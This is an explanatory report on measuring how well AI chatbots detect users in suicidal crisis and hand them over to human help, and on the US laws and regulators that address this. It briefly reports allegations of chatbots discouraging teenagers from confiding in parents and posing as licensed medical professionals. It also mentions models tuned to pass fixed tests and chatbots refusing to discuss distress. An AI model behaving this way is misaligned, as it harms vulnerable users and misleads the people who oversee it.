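A company can use a simple rule to decide how many cases to test. If a system misses none of n cases that needed a handover, its miss rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. With 60 cases the limit is 5%, because a system that missed one case in 20 would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 60 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

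| Claim | True cases needed, with no misses | Sessions to review at a 1% base rate | Users to review at a 0.15% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 80% | 15 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Sensitivity above 90% | 30 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Sensitivity above 95% | 60 | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Sensitivity above 99% | 300 | 30,000 | 200,000 |

The 1% is the rate in the random Ash sessions. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for weekly users, so clinicians would have to read a week of each user's conversations.

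These numbers are minimums. A detector with a true sensitivity of 98% has only a 30% chance of catching all 60 cases. If it misses one, the company needs about 95 cases to support the same claim.

If two clinicians each spent five minutes on every session, reviewing 6,000 sessions would take 1,000 hours. Reviewing 40,000 would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four people's work for a year. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford that, though a small company might struggle to.

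Reviewing mostly flagged sessions takes less clinician time, but it gives a poor estimate of the detector's sensitivity. Suppose clinicians confirm 900 true cases among the flagged sessions, then find two more in a random sample of 3,000 from the 98,000 unflagged sessions. Scaled up, those two suggest about 65 missed cases and a sensitivity of 93%. But a sample with two cases is consistent with anywhere from about 8 to 236 missed cases, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 99%. Narrowing that range requires reviewing more unflagged sessions.

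### Five stages of validation

A company can start with tests that affect no users and move towards outcomes that matter to them.

| Stage | What it can show | Main obstacle | Done with a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the system handles known kinds of crisis | Simulated users may not resemble real ones | Many times |
| Silent running | How many alerts a new detector would raise, and how many would be right | Someone may be in danger and only the silent detector has noticed | Partly, with Ash's judge on stored sessions |
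| Blinded random review | Missed cases and false alarms in real use | Strangers read private conversations | Yes, with 600 Ash sessions |
| Randomised trial | Which handover policy gets more people to help | Few users answer follow-up questions | Yes, on Koko's peer-support service |
| Linkage to health records | Later care, suicide attempts and deaths | The company must identify users and get their consent | Researchers have proposed it |

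Simulation is an obvious starting point, but it's hard to check how realistic the simulated crises are. Vowels and colleagues compared K-Bench's simulated patients with 50 real conversations and found considerable overlap in language. But the real conversations came from studies that had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only patients who weren't in crisis. Results can also depend on the style of the text. Krishnan and colleagues found that extra reasoning made models less accurate on long, untidy Reddit posts but more accurate on short statements written by clinicians. A company that tuned its system on tidy test messages could therefore make it worse for real users.

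In silent running, the new detector runs on real conversations, but only researchers see its output. The company can then count how many people each threshold would flag before any relative gets a message. But if the detector finds someone in danger whom the existing system missed, it would be hard to justify doing nothing. The company should decide in advance who will check urgent flags and what they may do. Testing on old conversations avoids this problem, but the results come too late to help the people in them. The Ash researchers worked with de-identified records, so they could not contact the three users the system had failed.

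Blinded random review is the best way to find missed cases, but it is intrusive. If 1% of conversations involve risk, clinicians would read 99 without risk for every one with it. Asking users for consent, as Slingshot did, is the fairest solution, but it leaves out people who don't want anyone to read their conversations, some of whom may be hiding suicidal thoughts.

### Testing a handover policy

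Only a trial can show whether a handover changes what people do. The clearest example tested an automated exchange about what keeps people from using crisis services, although it ran in 2017 on Koko, an anonymous peer-support service, long before today's companions. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Software and human moderators flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis. In the group offered the exchange, people who said they were unlikely to use crisis services could choose what was putting them off and read a short reply. For example, someone afraid of a police visit was told that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

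Only 652 of the 1,580 (41%) answered the follow-up survey, typically about 11 hours later. Response rates were similar across groups, which makes it less likely that missing answers explain the 23% increase in reported use of crisis services. But Koko held no identifying details, so the researchers could not check whether anyone had really called. The trial also left out people in crisis whom the software had missed, and in earlier testing the classifier alone had a sensitivity of 64%.

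The trial also shows that users' own accounts are an imperfect reference label. About 18% of the flagged users said the software had misread them, yet 41% of those in this group who answered the follow-up reported using a crisis service. Either some of them had needed help after all, or some answered the survey carelessly.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* is the protocol for a similar planned Dutch trial with people who report severe suicidal thoughts in an online self-test. The trial will measure whether these participants contact the national helpline.

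Withholding help from some people in crisis for the sake of a trial would be unethical. But a company could fairly compare two reasonable policies, such as repeating a referral after one refusal or after three, when nobody knows which is better. Everyone would still get crisis resources. Koko relied on its terms and conditions for consent, but a company that wants people to trust it with suicidal thoughts should ask for consent more openly.

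A trial that measured suicide attempts would have to be much larger. If 3% of flagged users would attempt suicide within six months and a better policy cut that by a fifth, researchers would need outcomes for about 23,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Koko's follow-up rate, they would have to enrol about 56,000. ChatGPT has enough at-risk users for such a trial, so tracking their outcomes would be harder than recruiting enough people.

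### Linking conversations to what happened next

Health services already compare clinicians' risk ratings with later events. *Machine learning models boost clinicians' ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes an analysis of 89,957 patients in the Boston area, in which researchers checked the ratings against emergency visits for suicide attempts over the next 90 and 180 days. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* explains that, for deaths, an Australian health service compares its records with death certificates and coroners' findings.

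Morrin and colleagues propose something similar for chatbots. Users would agree to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and episodes of self-harm. To protect users, researchers would keep names separate from transcripts and work in a secure environment with strict limits on access. A company could start with volunteers and a single health service. The volunteers might differ from other users, but even a few thousand would provide information that transcripts alone can't.

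Health records contain errors too. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, a study of 3.7 million patients, used diagnostic codes for suicide attempts. When experts checked the records, the codes were correct more than 70% of the time, so up to three in ten recorded attempts may not have been attempts. The records also leave out anyone who attempted suicide but never sought medical care.

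The linkage has to include users whom the system did not flag. If researchers follow up only flagged users, they can calculate the PPV but not the sensitivity, because they won't know how many cases the system missed. They should also follow up users who were flagged by mistake, to find out whether an unneeded notification led them to stop using the chatbot or avoid seeking care.

Successful handovers can also make a detector look less accurate than it is. If a user was about to attempt suicide and a notification prevented it, the user is recorded as flagged but unharmed, which looks like a false alarm. A system that prevented every attempt would appear to have a positive predictive value (PPV) of zero. Researchers can avoid this by running the detector silently for a period to measure how well it predicts harm, and using a randomised trial to measure how much harm the handover prevents.

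### Languages and groups of users

A good overall result can hide a failure in one group. If a tenth of Ash's users wrote in Spanish, a random sample of 6,000 sessions would include about 600 of theirs, with about six true cases if the base rate were the same. The company would know as little about its Spanish speakers as the 600-session review shows about users overall. To make the same claim about them, it would have to sample 6,000 Spanish sessions, and another 6,000 for teenagers or any other group it had reason to worry about.

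The available studies fall far short of this. The Ash audit doesn't break down its main results by language or type of user. Krishnan and colleagues used only English posts, and K-Bench used only English conversations. Koko didn't collect age, sex or location. Simulated profiles can include more kinds of people (40% of Sword's had minority racial backgrounds), but they can't show whether the model playing the patient writes as those people would.

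Translating an English test into Spanish is a useful first check, but it will miss the slang and indirect phrases that Spanish speakers use about suicide. Clinicians who speak the language would have to label real conversations. If a language has few users, the company may never find 60 true cases. It should then report the wide confidence interval rather than assume the English result applies.

### Updates and drift

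A validation result can go out of date within weeks. On one set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated scoring rated the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as 77% compliant with the company's rules and the October version, which had the same name, as 91% compliant. Another update could make the system worse, as could a change to the classifier or the instructions.

A company should repeat a fixed set of simulated tests before every release. OpenAI tested its May 2026 safety update on several models, but it used simulated high-risk conversations and reported no outcomes for users. A fixed set becomes less useful once developers train on it or adjust models to pass it, so the company also needs some hidden tests and fresh conversations.

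When only the detector has changed, the company can run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations and have clinicians review the ones they classify differently. This takes much less reviewing than a new random sample and shows which version catches more cases, but not which cases both miss. The method doesn't work when the conversational model has changed, because a different reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

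The number of flagged sessions can change because users change or because the measurement does. Ash's judge flagged 576 sessions in September and 224 in December, but most of that fall came from a higher threshold, which Stamatis and colleagues had introduced because the psychologists couldn't keep up with the false alarms. Only 258 of the September sessions would have met the December threshold, and the like-for-like fall from 258 to 224 is small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI also keeps changing its methods, but it could keep its figures comparable by scoring one sample with both the old and the new method each time.

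Detecting a gradual decline in sensitivity takes many cases. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 95% to 85%, a company would need about 140 true cases before the change and 140 after it. If 1% of sessions are true cases, that means reviewing about 14,000 random sessions each time. Between these large reviews, the company can track simpler measures every week, such as the share of users flagged and the share of flags that clinicians confirm. A sudden change in either is a reason to investigate, but the detector may have got worse even if both stay steady.

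### Reliance on the makers

Most of the evidence from real users comes from the companies that make the products, because they have the conversation records. Slingshot, for example, employed four of the six Ash researchers and helped fund the research of a fifth. Independent teams, such as Jafari's mostly Stanford-based group, usually have to rely on invented messages. They can therefore judge a chatbot's replies but not how often it fails real users.

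A study by a product's maker can still be good evidence. Stamatis and colleagues published enough detail for readers to recalculate the failure rate with a better denominator. But outsiders can't relabel the conversations, which are private for good reason, or check whether the sample was random. Slingshot could let an outside team draw the next sample, choose the clinicians, and publish the result whether or not it favours Ash. With 6,000 sessions instead of 600, the team could also check whether sensitivity remains at 100%.

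## Who sets the rules and checks them

Twelve American states have passed laws on AI companions. All of them require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. A company can comply with the California or New York law without finding out how many users its detector misses.

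### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service, video game characters that can't discuss mental health, and smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship.

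The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company sells it, so it probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. Legislators seem to have thought so, because in 2026 they used the same definition in a second law, named after Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT.

The crisis clause bars a company from letting its chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the company must publish the details on its website. The clause doesn't distinguish between levels of risk, so a helpline number is enough whether a user has a passing wish to be dead or a plan for suicide tonight.

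From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They have to describe their protocols and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a system works. Among a million users, at OpenAI's estimated base rate, the detector with 92% sensitivity and 99% specificity would trigger about 11,400 referrals. A detector with 50% sensitivity and 98.9% specificity would trigger about as many, but it would miss 750 people with signs of suicidal planning instead of 120.

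An earlier draft of the law would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to submit to regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. Trade groups including TechNet opposed that draft, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law still requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but companies don't have to report what they measure.

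Another clause could discourage good practice. Companies must report their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Legislators presumably meant responses that encourage suicide, but a cautious company might stop its chatbot from asking about suicide at all, even though the evidence suggests asking is safe.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A user could plausibly sue if they were harmed after the company failed to make a required referral, but not over unneeded referrals, which the law doesn't prohibit.

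### How other state laws compare

| Law | Must the company make a referral? | Must detection be accurate? | Must anyone measure the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes | No stated standard | Only the number of referrals |
| New York, 2025 companion law | Yes, once it detects risk | "Reasonable efforts" | No |
| Illinois, 2025 AI therapy law | No | No | No |
| California, Adam's Law (from July 2027) | Yes, for children | No stated standard | Auditors must describe how the company tested its safeguards |

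New York's law requires a protocol that includes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a referral "upon detection" (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). A company that misses someone despite reasonable efforts may have complied. Nobody has settled whether using a detector that misses a third of cases would count as reasonable. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*), which go to a suicide prevention fund (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025).

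In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Professionals may use AI for support tasks such as notes, but may not let it talk therapeutically with clients or detect their "emotions or mental states". Read literally, the rule against detection could stop a clinic from using AI to scan clients' messages for suicidal thoughts, as Cerebral did. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it may have little effect on a general assistant.

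Some of the laws that take effect in 2027 go further on handovers. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, a company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what else the chatbot does if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This rule addresses the problem that Nepal and colleagues found, although a company could interpret the rule to mean repeating the same phone number ten times or talking with the user about what is stopping them from calling.

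New York passed a second law in October 2026. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that it bans a dozen features for users under 18, including flattering them, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has a real relationship with them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends" and banned behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that tells a frightened teenager "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" might be offering support or claiming a relationship.

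More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, while ABC News describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that companies are helping to write the state bills and trying to exempt some of their key products.

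### Adam's Law

California's second law, SB 1119, passed with only four votes against, according to the California Senate. OpenAI supported it. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

The bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is weaker than that. If a company "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line, or both. A company could therefore comply by providing a call button, without alerting a parent. It has a firmer duty to tell a parent, where practicable, but only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because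 of the conversations.

The law sensibly allows a company to notify a parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and the company must tell the child about the notification. The 14-year-old with an abusive father in Common Sense Media's test should therefore get the crisis line instead, provided the company considers what she said about him.

Larger companies must also commission an independent child safety audit by January 2029, or before launch for later products, and then every two years. The auditor must describe how the company tested its safeguards, and the company must publish a summary. The attorney general can request the full report but must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits (CalMatters, 2026).

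### When a chatbot is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Regulators judge that intent largely from the maker's claims. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a device, and one sold as a friend usually isn't, even if both run on the same model and receive the same messages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also chooses not to regulate most low-risk wellness products, such as apps for managing stress.

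In November 2025 the FDA, which had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health, asked a panel of outside advisers how it should assess them. The panel discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, then versions with less supervision, including one for children. Members wanted evidence from clinical trials, a plan for users in crisis, and monitoring after release. The panel's advice isn't binding. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products, but it kept the distinction between wellness claims and claims to treat a disorder.

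From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the maker designed the chatbot to do so and the FDA regulates it as a device.

Britain and the European Union also start from the maker's intended purpose. Guidance from the British regulator, the MHRA, adds a second test of whether the software does something fairly complex with a patient's information or merely displays advice. The intake tool Limbic Access is certified in the second-lowest of four risk classes. Under EU rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in at least that class, so an outside body has to assess it. Software belongs in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause death or serious harm, as could be the case for a chatbot that decides who needs emergency care.

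Medical device regulation is the part of the current system most likely to require proper evidence that handovers to human care work. But most of the people this evidence would protect use general assistants, which the regulation doesn't cover because their makers don't claim to treat anyone.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states' lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law. In 2025 it asked OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Character.AI, Snap, xAI and others how they keep children and teenagers safe on companion chatbots, Axios reports. The commission does not appear to have published its findings. It has since begun a wider inquiry, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to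 Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Consumer law could make safety promises enforceable. If a company tells parents it will alert them when their child is in serious danger, and its own tests show that it rarely does, a regulator could call the promise deceptive. That risk gives the company a reason to make the alerts work, but it could also lead the company to promise less.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, claiming that the company had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (PBS News, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier also complained that OpenAI "never alerted authorities" to one user's specific plan to kill himself (The Capitolist, *Florida sues OpenAI*, 2026).

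The states that sued OpenAI in October also rely on consumer protection laws. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The allegations may all concern events before OpenAI launched its teen version in August. Fortune also reports that Meta agreed to stronger protections for children that month in an $18 billion settlement over social media, so coordinated state lawsuits can change products.

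The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania says it is suing Character.AI for a court order to stop the company's characters from posing as licensed medical professionals. Kentucky had recently sued the same company over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). Impersonation matters for handovers because someone who believes they are already talking to a doctor has less reason to see one.

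### What liability encourages

These cases mostly concern people whom a chatbot failed to help. If a company expects to pay for missed cases but not for unneeded notifications, it will set its thresholds too low. In the earlier example, the harm of an unneeded notification was a fifth of the benefit of a needed one, which gave a threshold of 17%. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm from unneeded notifications but all of the harm from missed cases, its own best threshold is about 2%. It would then notify someone about every user its detector flagged, which would do more harm than good.

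Liability can also discourage a company from collecting evidence that could be used against it. The Raine family's complaint relies on OpenAI's own records of flagged messages, which a company without a detector wouldn't have. The state laws make it hard for a company to go without a detector, but it can still avoid measuring how often the detector fails. If it never has clinicians review a random sample of conversations, no internal document can show that it knew it was missing, say, a third of cases.

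Adam's Law creates the same incentive because it requires a company to act when it "determines" that a child is in imminent danger. A company whose staff review suspicious conversations will have to act in some cases that a company with no reviewers might never identify. Courts might not accept the lack of a determination as an excuse, but a better law would apply whenever a company had good reason to suspect danger, even if no one there had reached a conclusion.

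Medicine has a partial solution in a 2005 American law that lets hospitals report errors to patient safety organisations and generally prevents plaintiffs from using those reports in court. A similar rule for chatbots could protect a company's error analysis while leaving the conversations and flags available as evidence. Families could still sue, and companies would have less reason to avoid counting their mistakes.

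### What competent oversight could demand

Saltz and Leibowicz report that the industry has no shared standard for when to hand a user over or how to measure whether the handover worked. They also report that legal worries and competition limit what companies tell each other.

The most direct proposals come from Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by William Agnew and three colleagues. They ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They want independent evaluators, access for outside auditors, mandatory reporting of test results, and a legal distinction between therapeutic products and general models.

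| Demand | Who requires or proposes something similar | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds and error rates | The Stanford brief, for test results | A duty to estimate missed cases and false alarms in real use |
| Incident reports | Adam's Law, for complaints from the public | A duty on companies to report failures they find themselves |
| Independent audit | Adam's Law and the Stanford brief | A clear right to sample conversations |
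| A named clinician | England's health service, for software it uses | An equivalent for general assistants |
| Notice of model updates | Adam's Law, as a new risk assessment before a major change | A public notice when handovers change |

Published error rates would help most, because every other check depends on them. For each step of the ladder, a company could publish its threshold, the number of users it flagged, the share of flags that clinicians confirmed, and a random-sample estimate of how many cases it missed. Reporters and researchers could then tell apart the two detectors that look identical under SB 243.

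An audit could confirm those figures only if the auditor can see real conversations. Adam's Law gives auditors "all documentation reasonably necessary" for their work, which may or may not include conversations. An auditor who sees only the company's policies and test results can confirm that the company has a protocol, but can't find the cases its detector missed.

England's health service requires companies that supply it with health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. A similar officer could approve a chatbot's thresholds for handing users over to human care and be accountable for them when something goes wrong. The officer would need enough authority to delay a release, or they might take the blame for other people's decisions.

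Notice of updates matters because a new model can respond differently to the same message, as Nepal and colleagues found with repeated referrals. A company could run a fixed set of crisis conversations before each release and publish any large change in the results. The FDA already lets device makers agree with it in advance on which updates they can make without new approval.

### Objections from privacy, cost and access

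Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because auditors would have to read private conversations, mostly from people who were never in danger. Adam's Law also requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone most of the protections for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Some adults may not want to prove who they are before talking about suicide. If a conversation shows a serious risk to a child, the company must keep it for at least three years, which creates a sensitive archive.

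Consent and tight security can reduce the harm from audits. Auditors could read conversations on the company's premises with users' names removed, and Adam's Law already lets companies stop them from copying material. SB 243 bars personal information from the annual reports. Some intrusion would remain, but companies such as OpenAI already have staff who read flagged conversations. Auditing a few thousand conversations from users who agreed to take part would add little to that intrusion, and could show whether the staff reviews help users.

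Business groups object to the cost of SB 1119. According to a California Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would hurt startups most. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, which have also received little attention in the large tests.

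The most useful check, having clinicians review a random sample of sessions, is fairly cheap. By the earlier calculation, reviewing 6,000 sessions would take them about 1,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $100,000, or 0.02% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million limit. A small startup could review 600 sessions for $10,000 and publish the results with their wide range of uncertainty. Authorisation as a medical device costs far more. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, closed its app in 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

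Woebot's closure also illustrates the objection about access. Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some users would therefore have nobody to turn to without a chatbot. According to a California Legislature analysis, Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2025 because he wanted protections that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for children. Connecticut's law comes closer to such a ban. Tobey and colleagues report that, with narrow exceptions, it bars companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably provide mental health services. Companies may find it easiest to comply by making their chatbots refuse to talk to teenagers about distress.

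This objection is much stronger against bans than against measurement. If companies had to report false alarms and abandoned conversations as well as missed cases, a chatbot that refused to talk to anyone in distress would score badly. Limits on use also need exceptions. Adam's Law ends a child's session after one hour by default, and that clause makes no exception for a child in crisis. Legislators could let the conversation continue until the child has reached someone.
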